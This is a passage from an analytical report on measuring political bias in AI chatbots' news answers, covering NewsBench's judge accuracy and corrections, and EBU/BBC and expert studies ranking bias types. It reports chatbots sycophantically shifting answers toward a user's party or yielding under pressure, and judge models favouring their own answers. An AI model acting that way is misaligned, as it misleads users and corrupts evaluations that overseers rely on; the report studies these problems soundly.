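| Lean (left, right or neither) | 0.65 | 0.73 | 78% | GPT-5.4 |
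| Factuality (is a claim true?) | 0.39 | 0.69 | 74% | GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 |

In its launch post, Forum AI says that its judges reached "86% agreement" with the experts, but of these three judges, only the neutrality judge did.

Experts agreed more about neutrality than about facts. Most of their factual disputes were about how strictly to apply the standard. For example, one claim was that "most states" openly see a serious legitimacy deficit in the structure of the UN Security Council. Experts could accept the same evidence and still disagree about whether it justified "most".

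High agreement on neutrality shows that experts can apply the rules consistently, but it doesn't show that the rules are fair. If a rule favoured one party, experts who followed it carefully would still agree. The test sets are also small, so the agreement figures are imprecise. The 95% confidence intervals are 0.60 to 0.83 for neutrality and 0.51 to 0.78 for lean.

### What the judges found

The researchers tested the versions available on 10 May 2026, with web search enabled and reasoning effort set to high. The last column shows each ratio as a share of the failures that had a clear direction.

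| Model | Passed neutrality | Ratio of failures | Share in the main direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.0% | 4.9 left to 1 right | 83% left |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 82.2% | 12.7 left to 1 right | 93% left |
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.5) | 74.8% | 15.5 left to 1 right | 94% left |
| Grok 4.3 | 70.1% | 4.2 right to 1 left | 81% right |

The ratios make some differences look larger than they are. ChatGPT's 15.5 seems well above Claude's 12.7, but the left-leaning shares of their failures differ by about one percentage point. High ratios are also very sensitive to the judge's mistakes. If a chatbot's failures all lean left but the judge labels 6% of them as right-leaning, the reported ratio would be 94 to 6, or about 16 to 1, when the true ratio is infinite. The direction of each model's lean is therefore much more certain than the size of its ratio.

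Forum AI also says that the pattern "hardened" on election prompts, which is true of Claude and Gemini but not of ChatGPT or Grok. All of Claude's directional failures on these prompts leaned left, as did 90% of Gemini's. ChatGPT's left-leaning share was 92% and Grok's right-leaning share was 76%, both slightly lower than in the full test.

### Correcting a failure rate for judge error

On average, the four models failed the neutrality test 22.5% of the time. That is the share of answers the judge flagged, which can differ from the share that experts would have flagged. The difference depends on two properties of the judge. Sensitivity is the share of truly non-neutral answers that it flags (the same as recall), and specificity is the share of neutral answers that it passes. The flagged answers include both correct flags and false alarms:

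observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives the correction:

corrected rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends the formula, which dates from 1978, for judge models. The paper shows that an imperfect judge overstates low rates and understates high ones.

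*NewsBench* gives the neutrality judge's recall only as an average over the two categories, 0.85. This means that sensitivity and specificity add up to 1.70, but not how they divide. Two possible divisions show why this matters:

| | Both 0.85 | Sensitivity 0.75, specificity 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Truly non-neutral answers per 1,000 | 107 | 250 |
| Correct flags | 91 | 187 or 188 |
| False alarms | 134 | 37 or 38 |
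| All flags | 225 | 225 |
| **True failure rate** | **11%** | **25%** |

The same reported rate could therefore be twice the true rate or slightly below it. If it were twice the true rate, most of the flags would be false alarms.

These two cases are illustrations, not estimates. The paper's other averages help narrow the range. For example, a test set of 160 answers would reproduce all the precision, recall and F1 averages if 57 answers were non-neutral and the judge missed 11 of those and wrongly flagged 11 of the others. Sensitivity would then be 0.81 and specificity 0.89, giving a corrected rate of about 17%. But the same number of mistakes would also fit the averages if 103 of the 160 answers were non-neutral, and the corrected rate would then be only about 5%.

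Even the 17% would be uncertain, because it relies on 160 expert labels. Lee and colleagues' proposed method would give it a 95% confidence interval of about 8% to 24%. Grading more chatbot answers would barely narrow that interval, since nearly all the uncertainty comes from the labels.

Publishing the four counts behind the averages would remove much of the guesswork. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of reviews of scientific papers, reports them for its own judge, which decided whether two review comments were similar. The judge correctly identified 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones, and anyone can use these counts to repeat the correction.

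Comparing models is harder than estimating one model's failure rate, because the judge's error rates may differ between models. If the judge had a sensitivity of 0.81 and a specificity of 0.89 for every model, the corrected failure rate would be about 10% for Claude and 21% for ChatGPT. But if the judge caught only 60% of the failures in Claude's answers and wrongly flagged 5% of the neutral ones, Claude's corrected rate would be 23%, higher than ChatGPT's.

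A judge can be much less accurate on one model's answers than on another's. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had judges mark two models' answers to exam questions and measured judge quality as sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. On biology questions, one judge scored 0.53 for answers from Qwen 2.5 but only 0.18 for answers from Gemma 3. Using a single error rate for both models can lead to a confident but wrong conclusion about which is better, so Fiedler recommends checking the judge separately on each model. The neutrality judge scores 0.70 overall on the same measure, but its paper gives no separate scores for the four chatbots.

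### Counting claims or counting answers

For factuality, the benchmark splits each answer into separate claims and checks each one. The results can then describe claims or whole answers:

| Model | Claims per answer | Average share of an answer's claims that are false | Answers with at least one false claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.5) | 13.9 | 0.85% | 8.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.5 | 3.07% | 24.6% |
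| Grok 4.3 | 19.0 | 3.62% | 42.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17.0 | 4.30% | 41.1% |

Grok had a lower rate of false claims than Claude, but more of Grok's answers contained at least one, partly because Grok made more claims per answer. Claude's false claims must also have been more concentrated in particular answers. If errors had occurred independently at these rates, about 53% of Claude's answers and 50% of Grok's would have contained at least one.

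Comparing Grok with Gemini shows the effect of length more clearly. Gemini's claims were false only 15% less often than Grok's, but its answers contained a false claim 43% less often, largely because they made far fewer claims. The share of answers with a false claim measures how often readers will encounter an error, but it favors chatbots that say less, so a fair comparison needs both figures.

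The unit also matters when correcting for judge error. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of judges that check customer transactions, warns against combining a judge's error rate for one unit with a failure rate for another. The factuality judge's test measured its mistakes on single claims, but the headline figures count answers. A judge that wrongly flagged 1% of true claims would fail 16% of fully accurate answers with 17 claims each (1 − 0.99¹⁷).

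Correcting the claim rates doesn't work either. The published averages imply that the judge rejected about 27% of the test claims that experts considered true. At that rate, it would have flagged more than a quarter of each model's claims in the main test, but it flagged at most 4.3%. The formula would therefore give an impossible negative share of false claims. The test claims were probably much harder than typical ones.

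The researchers acknowledge that the judge rejects too many claims. A senior fact-checker reviewed more than 200 claims that the judge had called false and the experts had called true. In 60% of them, the fact-checker either agreed with the judge or found the claim ambiguous. Counting these, the researchers say, roughly 85% of the judge's "false" verdicts were correct or defensible. But under their guidelines, raters should mark ambiguous claims as true, so some of the "defensible" verdicts still break the rules the judge was built to apply.

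Combining several tests raises the failure rate further. Forum AI announced that an answer about the midterms had a 90% chance of being flawed, meaning that it failed at least one of the tests for accuracy, lean and sources. The 90% figure is therefore not a rate of political bias. Nearly 36% of the answers had a factual error, according to a Bloomberg report in The Star, a Malaysian newspaper, so at least 54% must have failed only on lean or sources. That is surprisingly high, because across all topics about 22% of answers failed on neutrality and 15% cited state-controlled media. Either election answers did far worse than average on these tests, or the count included other source problems, such as commercial sources.

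### Judges that grade their own relatives

Two of the four chatbots' developers also supplied the judges. A Claude model judged Claude's neutrality, and GPT-5.5 helped check the facts in its own answers. ChatGPT scored highest on factuality by a wide margin. It may be the most accurate, and the judge could search the web for evidence, but a judge may also overlook mistakes that it would make itself.

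Language models can favor their own answers even when grading against explicit yes-or-no rules. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) tested judges on rules that a program could check, such as whether an answer contained a comma. When an answer broke a rule, some judges were over 50% more likely to miss the violation if they had written the answer themselves. On medical conversations, GPT-5 overrated itself by about 4 points compared with a panel of judges. The effect varied by model and task. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, showed it on computer code but not on medical conversations. A majority vote of five judges from different model families reduced the bias but did not eliminate it.

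Hiding the models' names may not reduce self-preference much. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), which also tested medical answers, hiding the names removed only about 8% of the preference. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found no self-preference in blind grading, but its judges rated sets of story constraints chosen from a shared list, so there was no writing style to prefer. Together, the results suggest that judges respond to familiar style or content even when the author is hidden, and a chatbot's answer about the news has plenty of both.

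The choice of judge can also change the overall result. In *Clash of Languages*, Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026) had three models grade the same 2,419 pairs of texts, with one text in each pair for a position and one against it. Gemini 3 Flash rated 85.9% of the pairs even-handed, and GPT-5.4-mini rated 97.2%. The researchers examined 12 pairs on which the two differed and agreed with Gemini's grade on 11. GPT tended to pass any pair in which both texts had substantial content, even if one avoided the request. The third judge, Cohere's Command-A, rated its own texts 12.9 percentage points more even-handed than the other two judges did. But all three sets of grades showed the same direction of bias and the same problem topics, so these findings are more reliable than the overall pass rate.

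Adding judges does not remove a bias that they share. Khetan and Khetan's *PoliticsBench* (2026) gave three judges control answers written to be left-leaning, right-leaning and balanced. On a scale where positive scores mean left, the average scores were 50.1 for left-leaning, −62.3 for right-leaning and 15.5 for balanced. The judges agreed closely, but they placed the "balanced" answer left of centre. Either their zero point was off or the answer was not quite balanced, and agreement between the judges can't show which.

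Good study design can reduce these problems. Abboud and colleagues chose a judge from a company whose models they were not testing, regraded every pair with a second judge from another family, and had two people grade 50 pairs without seeing the judges' scores. Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) describes a Princeton audit in which 160 ChatGPT users asked the same questions with the chatbot's memory on and off. Judge models from Anthropic and OpenAI rated the answers without knowing which were personalised. If a judge rated every answer slightly too far left, the error would cancel out when the two conditions were compared. With memory on, answers moved 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's party. This design can help show what changes a chatbot's slant, but it can't establish where the neutral point is.

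### Secret rules and commercial interests

*NewsBench* describes its prompt types and some of its rules, but the full flowcharts are proprietary. Keeping them secret makes it harder for developers to train a model to pass the test, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether a rule favours one side. The researchers reply that reasonable people can disagree with their rules and that they describe them for transparency, but outsiders need to read the rules to dispute them properly. One of the researchers, Andrew Hall, has asked AI companies to publish how their models decide that a question is settled, and it would be fair to ask the same of the benchmark. According to Bloomberg, Anthropic said it would welcome a chance to review the data behind the results.

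Forum AI also sells services to the market it grades. Axios' *Campbell Brown co-launches Forum AI* (2025) reports that the company evaluates AI systems for a monthly fee and provides data for training them. Its early investors include the venture fund of Perplexity, which competes with the four chatbots. HumanX's *Campbell Brown* describes Forum AI's clients as AI labs, enterprises and government contractors that must meet new requirements on bias and neutrality. Poor results for the leading chatbots make these services look more necessary.

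Brown replies that AI companies are "grading their own homework". Forum AI's *How We Pick the Right Experts to Evaluate AI* argues that the company's experts are harder to pressure than anonymous raters because they have public reputations to protect. This is a reasonable safeguard for the rules and gold labels, although Axios notes that some of the experts are paid and others own shares in the company. It protects the automated verdicts less, because the experts never see most of them. AI companies benefit from high scores and Forum AI benefits from low ones, so a finding would be more convincing if both sides' tests supported it.

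Another objection is that readers have to trust Forum AI's selection of experts, because the company wants people from both parties but rejects a strict requirement for equal numbers. It values the ability to represent opposing views fairly more than exact balance. That is sensible, since an evenly split panel of fierce partisans could still write bad rules. Reporting agreement separately for liberal and conservative experts would show whether both groups apply the rules in the same way.

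The judges also give a single verdict even where experts may disagree. Forum AI's *We're Teaching AI to Think Like World-Class Experts* says that the system captures the "central tendency" of expert judgement, and that the hardest cases go to a bipartisan panel and the company's leadership. Publishing how often the experts disagreed would help readers distinguish clear failures from disputed ones.

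The lean ratios apply only to the US left and right. An answer that favours one foreign government over another might fail the neutrality test, but it would have no clear left or right lean, so the ratio would leave it out. The researchers plan to add other scales, such as Western versus non-Western.

The rankings depend heavily on what a test counts as neutral. In Vetto's test of long conversations with a persistent user, Grok 4.3 came first, passing 72% of the time, and Gemini 3.1 Pro came last with 30%. In Forum AI's test, Gemini came first on neutrality and Grok last. Both results could be right, because a chatbot that gives balanced single answers may still yield under pressure, while one that starts with a slant may hold its position.

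## Which types of bias occur most often

Studies differ in their questions, the models they test and their thresholds for a fault, so their rates cannot be ranked directly against each other. A ranking has to come from a study in which graders checked the same answers for several problems. The largest such study with human graders is the one the EBU and the BBC published in October 2025.

Like most of the others, it counts faults without recording which side each one helps. The rates therefore show how often an answer had a fault that could make it biased, not how often chatbots were biased.

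### The EBU and BBC study

The 22 broadcasters worked in 14 languages. They chose 30 core questions from real audience searches, such as "Why did the US bomb Yemen?" Between 24 May and 10 June 2025, they put these questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. At the time, ChatGPT ran on GPT-4o and Gemini ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Broadcasters that normally block AI companies lifted their blocks for the test.

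In all, 271 journalists graded 2,709 answers to the core questions and 353 answers to optional local ones, without knowing which assistant had written them. For each criterion they chose between no issues, some issues and significant issues, such as errors that could materially mislead a reader. EBU reports that 45% of the core answers had at least one significant issue and 81% had at least a minor one. The published counts give both levels for each category:

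| Problem | Significant | Significant or minor |
|---|---|---|
| Sourcing | 31% | 56% |
| Accuracy | 20% | 48% |
| Context | 14% | 45% |
| Opinion versus fact | 6% | 24% |
| Editorialising | 6% | 20% |

(The 20% for accuracy includes misquotations, but the 48% leaves out answers whose only inaccuracy was in a quotation. The editorialising rates cover only the 2,221 answers that used the broadcaster's content or claimed to.)

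The context category covers both the facts and the viewpoints that a non-expert needs, so it combines informational bias with balance. According to a ChatGPT answer, climate change had intensified 25 of the 219 extreme weather events analysed in 2024. Researchers had studied only 29 of them in detail, so the share was 86%, not 11%. Copilot's answer about Chinese exports cited an article on a radio debate and gave only one of the two opposing views.

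The opinion-versus-fact category concerns attribution. Copilot, for example, stated as fact that NATO membership provides "the best security guarantees in modern history", a claim it took from an interview with a Czech politician. The editorialising category is closest to framing, as when Perplexity wrote that Donald Trump had used a "politically motivated" formula for tariffs, though neither source it cited described the formula that way. The accuracy category consists mainly of plain errors. In May 2025, for example, ChatGPT named Pope Francis, who had died in April, as the current pope.

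The rates of significant issues in the five categories add up to far more than 45% because one answer can fail in several ways. The published figures imply that a flawed answer had significant issues in about 1.7 categories on average. For example, when asked whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, Gemini made several errors, most of them because it relied on a satirical Radio France segment. It presented the segment's jokes as fact, altered a quotation from it, linked to a video from *The Telegraph* instead of the segment and gave no background.

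Sourcing issues are the most common type because Gemini had so many of them. The next table gives the share of each assistant's answers with a significant issue. The accuracy column excludes answers whose only inaccuracy was in a quotation.

| Assistant | Sourcing | Accuracy | Context | Opinion versus fact | Editorialising |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 24% | 20% | 10% | 8% | 4% |
| Copilot | 15% | 18% | 23% | 6% | 3% |
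| Gemini | 72% | 14% | 13% | 6% | 11% |
| Perplexity | 15% | 16% | 10% | 6% | 7% |
| All except Gemini | 18% | 18% | 14% | 7% | 5% |

Sourcing and accuracy problems are equally common when Gemini is excluded. Copilot's most common problem was missing context, which journalists at the Swedish broadcaster SVT attributed to its short answers. Gemini gave no link to a specific page in 42% of its answers. In 54%, it made a wrong or uncheckable claim about its sources, such as "according to RTVE". No other assistant did this in more than 4% of its answers. The EBU suggests that Gemini may have responded to the instruction about sources only by naming them in its text, so ordinary users might see this fault less often.

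The share of answers with a significant issue also varied widely between broadcasters, from 26% to 67%, although chance alone would put most of them between about 36% and 54%. Rates for context ranged from 4% to 24% and for sourcing from 14% to 51%. Language cannot explain all of this variation, because DW, Germany's international broadcaster, and the BBC both asked their questions in English, yet DW found significant issues in 53% of its answers and the BBC in 37%. The BBC figure includes some local questions, and the assistants may have handled the two websites differently, but the journalists may also have differed in strictness. The order of the categories is therefore more reliable than the percentages.

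### The BBC's first study and the search for a repeat

The BBC had run a smaller test in December 2024, asking the same four assistants 100 questions about the news, and published the results in February 2025. BBC journalists with expertise in each subject graded the answers, according to Press Gazette, a news site about journalism. Their criteria included impartiality, which the larger study did not score separately. Significant issues appeared in 51% of the answers, and 91% had at least some issues, according to Research Live's *BBC research finds ‘significant issues’ over accuracy of AI responses*. The most common problems were inaccuracy, poor sourcing and missing context.

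EBU compares these results with the BBC's share of the later study:

| Significant issues | December 2024 (362 answers) | May–June 2025 (237 answers) |
|---|---|---|
| Any | 51% | 37% |
| Accuracy | 31% | 25% |
| Context | 22% | 13% |
| Opinion versus fact | 12% | 3% |

The order of the three categories stayed the same. With samples of this size, the fall in accuracy problems could be due to chance, but the other falls are probably too large for that. Even so, the assistants may have improved less than the figures suggest, because the broadcasters had to settle the later questions further in advance, so fewer of them concerned fast-moving stories, which assistants handle badly. On the other hand, the first test used paid versions of three of the assistants and the second used free ones.

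There appears to be no full repeat of the EBU research from 2026. EBU said in 2025 that it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis, but it was still citing the October 2025 figures in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). An NPR and NewsGuard test of foreign propaganda that summer, reported in Huo's *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (2026), can't be used to update the ranking because it did not score context, opinion or editorialising separately.

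### Experts in 15 countries

Missing material was also the main weakness of chatbots' answers in a study of subjects beyond the news. *Evaluating Free AI Chatbots on Civic and Human-Rights Topics* (Dragomir, Autheman and colleagues, 2026) tested the free versions of eight chatbots during 2025 on 30 topics, including caste in India, the Argentine military dictatorship and Britain's National Health Service. For each topic, a local or subject expert wrote or checked a one-paragraph reference description. A separate group of experts used the description for orientation and scored the chatbots' answers to short, neutral prompts in English and local languages.

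The experts gave each answer 1 to 5 points on four criteria. Neutrality meant avoiding partisan or advocacy language, and tone meant a style fit for professional use. Factuality covered the accuracy of the facts, and balance covered the fair inclusion of relevant sides, people and aspects of the issue. The table shows some of the lower and higher country averages:

| Criterion | Lower averages | Higher averages |
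|---|---|---|
| Neutrality | 3.75 (Argentina, Indonesia) | 4.69 (United Kingdom) |
| Tone | 4.00 (Argentina, Indonesia) | 4.56 (United Kingdom) |
| Factuality | 3.75–3.81 (Mexico, Romania, Colombia) | 4.38 (Brazil, Egypt) |
| Balance | 3.38 (Peru) | 4.12 (Brazil) |

Answers did worst on balance, especially on historical memory and corruption. Answers about Romania's health system described low spending and staff shortages but largely left out its hospital fires, infection scandals and corruption cases. Answers about French secularism often omitted the 2004 law on religious symbols in schools and the 2010 ban on face coverings. An evaluator commented, for example, that one answer "maintains high neutrality but omits concrete scandals".

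A neutrality score based on wording can miss informational bias. Leaving out scandals may also favour whoever is in charge. Chatbots described Egypt's formal system well but varied in how clearly they explained that the state disqualifies candidates and imprisons challengers. Dragomir and colleagues did not count which side the omissions helped, so this possible bias towards the authorities is untested.

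The scores are averages, so they cannot show how often an answer was unbalanced. A country could average 3.5 because every answer was mediocre or because half were excellent and half were poor. The study doesn't report how closely the evaluators agreed. Specialists may expect more detail than a short paragraph can hold, which would lower the balance scores even for a sensible summary.

### The main studies side by side

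The table adds three studies that used judge models to score more than one problem: *NewsBench*, OpenAI's test of ChatGPT, and the sycophancy study by Fu, Meng and colleagues.

| Study | Problems and rates | Measure | Questions | Models | Date of answers or study | Graders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBC, first test | Accuracy 31%, context 22%, opinion versus fact 12% | Answers with a significant issue | 100 about the news | ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity | December 2024 | BBC journalists |
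| BBC, second test | Accuracy 25%, context 13%, opinion versus fact 3% | Answers with a significant issue | Core and local news questions | The same four, free versions | May–June 2025 | BBC journalists |
| EBU, all broadcasters | Sourcing 31%, accuracy 20%, context 14%, opinion versus fact 6%, editorialising 6% | Answers with a significant issue | 30 about the news | The same four, free versions | May–June 2025 | Journalists from 22 broadcasters |
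| Dragomir and colleagues | Balance weakest, neutrality and tone consistently high | Average scores from 1 to 5 | 30 sensitive national topics | Eight free chatbots | 2025 | Regional and subject experts |
| *NewsBench* | Commercial source 45%, false claim 29%, not neutral 22.5%, state-controlled source 15% | Answers with at least one such fault | News and politics, including loaded prompts | ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok | May 2026 | Judge models |
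| OpenAI | Personal opinion, asymmetric coverage and escalation most common; refusal and invalidation rare | Bias scores from 0 to 1 | 100 political topics, from neutral to charged | OpenAI models | 2025 | Judge model |
| Fu, Meng and colleagues | One position treated as the only defensible one 18–49%, one side's material omitted 9–39% | Share of comments; the higher figures are for users who revealed an identity and an opinion | Invented political news | 13 models | 2026 | Three judge models |

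Comparisons within a row are the safest because the same graders scored the same answers, though each category's rate still depends on how strictly its rule defines a fault. Readers can also compare the two BBC rows if they allow for the change in questions. The EBU row includes the BBC's second test, so the two do not independently confirm each other.

The EBU study and the study by Dragomir and colleagues can be compared only on how they rank types of bias. Both used people to judge the answers and asked neutral questions, and EBU's context category overlaps with the other study's balance score. In both studies, answers did worse on missing material than on partisan or editorial wording.

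*NewsBench* fails an answer for a single false claim, while EBU's 20% for accuracy includes only significant inaccuracies, so the higher 29% in *NewsBench* doesn't show that chatbots became less accurate. Including minor inaccuracies raises EBU's rate to 48%. Neither EBU's figures nor the *NewsBench* figure measures change between 2025 and 2026.

### What changes the order

The rate of significant issues varies widely by question. Leaving sourcing aside, EBU found them in 48% of answers to "Is Trump starting a trade war?" but only 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. The six worst questions averaged 44% and the six best 15%. Non-political questions could also have high rates, such as 47% for one about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake. EBU links problems with fast-moving stories like this one to difficulty handling changing information, and problems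 with questions about Viktor Orbán and climate change to difficulty separating fact from opinion. A test with more breaking news would probably rank accuracy problems higher, and one with more disputed judgements would probably rank attribution problems higher.

Tests that use neutral prompts also miss some types of bias. Both the EBU and Dragomir et al. asked short, neutral questions, which are unlikely to elicit flattery. Charged prompts produced more bias in OpenAI's test, and omissions were more common in the sycophancy study when the user had revealed an identity or opinion.

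Verdicts were more common than omissions in the sycophancy study, even when the model had no information about the user. The study had models comment on the news, which is more likely to produce a verdict than answering a factual question. The EBU study's ranking of bias types may therefore not apply when people ask a chatbot what to think.

The choice of questions can also change which chatbot ranks highest. Dragomir and colleagues gave Grok the highest overall average, 4.59 out of 5, followed by Gemini with 4.35. But Grok came last for neutrality in *NewsBench*, which tested newer versions and included loaded prompts about US politics.

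Sourcing is the most common type of bias in the EBU's study if all sourcing faults count as bias. If they don't, and accuracy problems are set aside as factual errors, context comes first. Some sourcing faults clearly favour a side. When asked how long Vladimir Putin had been president, Gemini cited two Kremlin pages and a Russian embassy, and did not explain that two constitutional changes had helped him stay in power.

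Many other sourcing faults don't favour any side. About a third of the significant sourcing issues in the study were Gemini answers without a direct link, which makes an answer harder to check but doesn't in itself bias it. The EBU doesn't publish how many answers relied unfairly on partisan sources, so the share of sourcing faults that involve bias is unknown.

Broad categories also tend to rank higher than narrow ones. The *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* lists 14 types of sourcing failure but only two types of omission, one for missing facts and one for missing viewpoints. It places sycophancy and refusals under "operational issues", outside the five criteria that the journalists scored, so EBU's study did not measure how often sycophancy occurs.

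### Undercounted and inflated types

Omission is probably the most undercounted type. A journalist can see in seconds that an answer has no links, but has to know a missing fact or look for it to notice that it is missing. EBU reports that fully checking a single answer could take hours. Its quality checks are also better at removing false alarms than at finding missed faults, because project teams checked whether the significant issues journalists had flagged had clear evidence and were correctly classified. Such evidence is harder to produce for an omission than for a broken link.

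If the journalists caught 90% of the significant sourcing problems but only half of the context problems, with no false alarms, the true rates would be 34% for sourcing (31 ÷ 0.9) and 28% for context (14 ÷ 0.5). Without Gemini, they would be 20% and 28%, so context problems would be more common. Nobody has measured how many problems the journalists missed, but a plausible difference in detection could reverse the order.

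The earlier evidence that judge models overlook omissions applies most directly to the last three rows of the table. It applies less to the journalists, since physicians in the medical research caught omissions about as often as other errors. The reference descriptions in the 15-country study may have helped its experts the way a list of facts helps a judge model. That could partly explain why balance was weakest there, as could the experts' high expectations.

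Framing may be undercounted too. EBU's editorialising category covers only wording that readers might attribute to the participating broadcaster. Most leading models framed more than half of their summaries of political news under Pastorino and Moosavi's broader definition. Framing can't be ranked reliably because its measured frequency ranges from 6% to more than half of answers, depending on the definition.

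The rate for sourcing is the most likely to be inflated. In EBU's study, the instruction about sources and the journalists' interest in how assistants treated their employers could both have raised it. The *NewsBench* rates for commercial and state-controlled sources also rise with the number of links in an answer. A test's format can also inflate the rate of one-sidedness, as with the 30-word limit in The Washington Post's test.

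### A ranking for neutral news questions

The evidence supports only a partial ranking, for neutral questions about the news:

| Place | Type of fault | Confidence | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, if every sourcing fault counts as bias | Poor or misleading sourcing | Moderate | It leads EBU's study, but largely because of Gemini |
| First otherwise | Missing facts or viewpoints | Moderate | Context outranks opinion and editorialising in EBU's study, and balance is the weakest score in the 15-country study |
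| Next, roughly level | Opinion presented as fact, and editorial wording | Moderate that both rank below omission, low for their order | Both have a rate of 6%, but a broader definition of framing could move it up |
| Last | Refusal to answer | High | Assistants refused only 17 of EBU's 3,113 core and local questions |

Refusals rank low in the table, but chatbots refuse requests for voting advice or satire about a head of state much more often. The table omits sycophancy because neutral, single questions barely test it, and it omits differences between countries and languages because measuring them requires matched questions. In an example from EBU, ChatGPT told a Canadian broadcaster that Trump's trade war mainly targeted Canada and Mexico, while Perplexity told a Belgian broadcaster that it mainly targeted the European Union. Both the assistant and the country changed, so the example cannot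 show which caused the difference in the answers.

OpenAI's test provides the best available ranking of bias types by frequency for charged political prompts, but confidence in it is low because OpenAI graded its own models. To produce a better ranking, people would need to score answers to neutral and charged versions of the same questions against a list of relevant facts, and record which side each fault helped.
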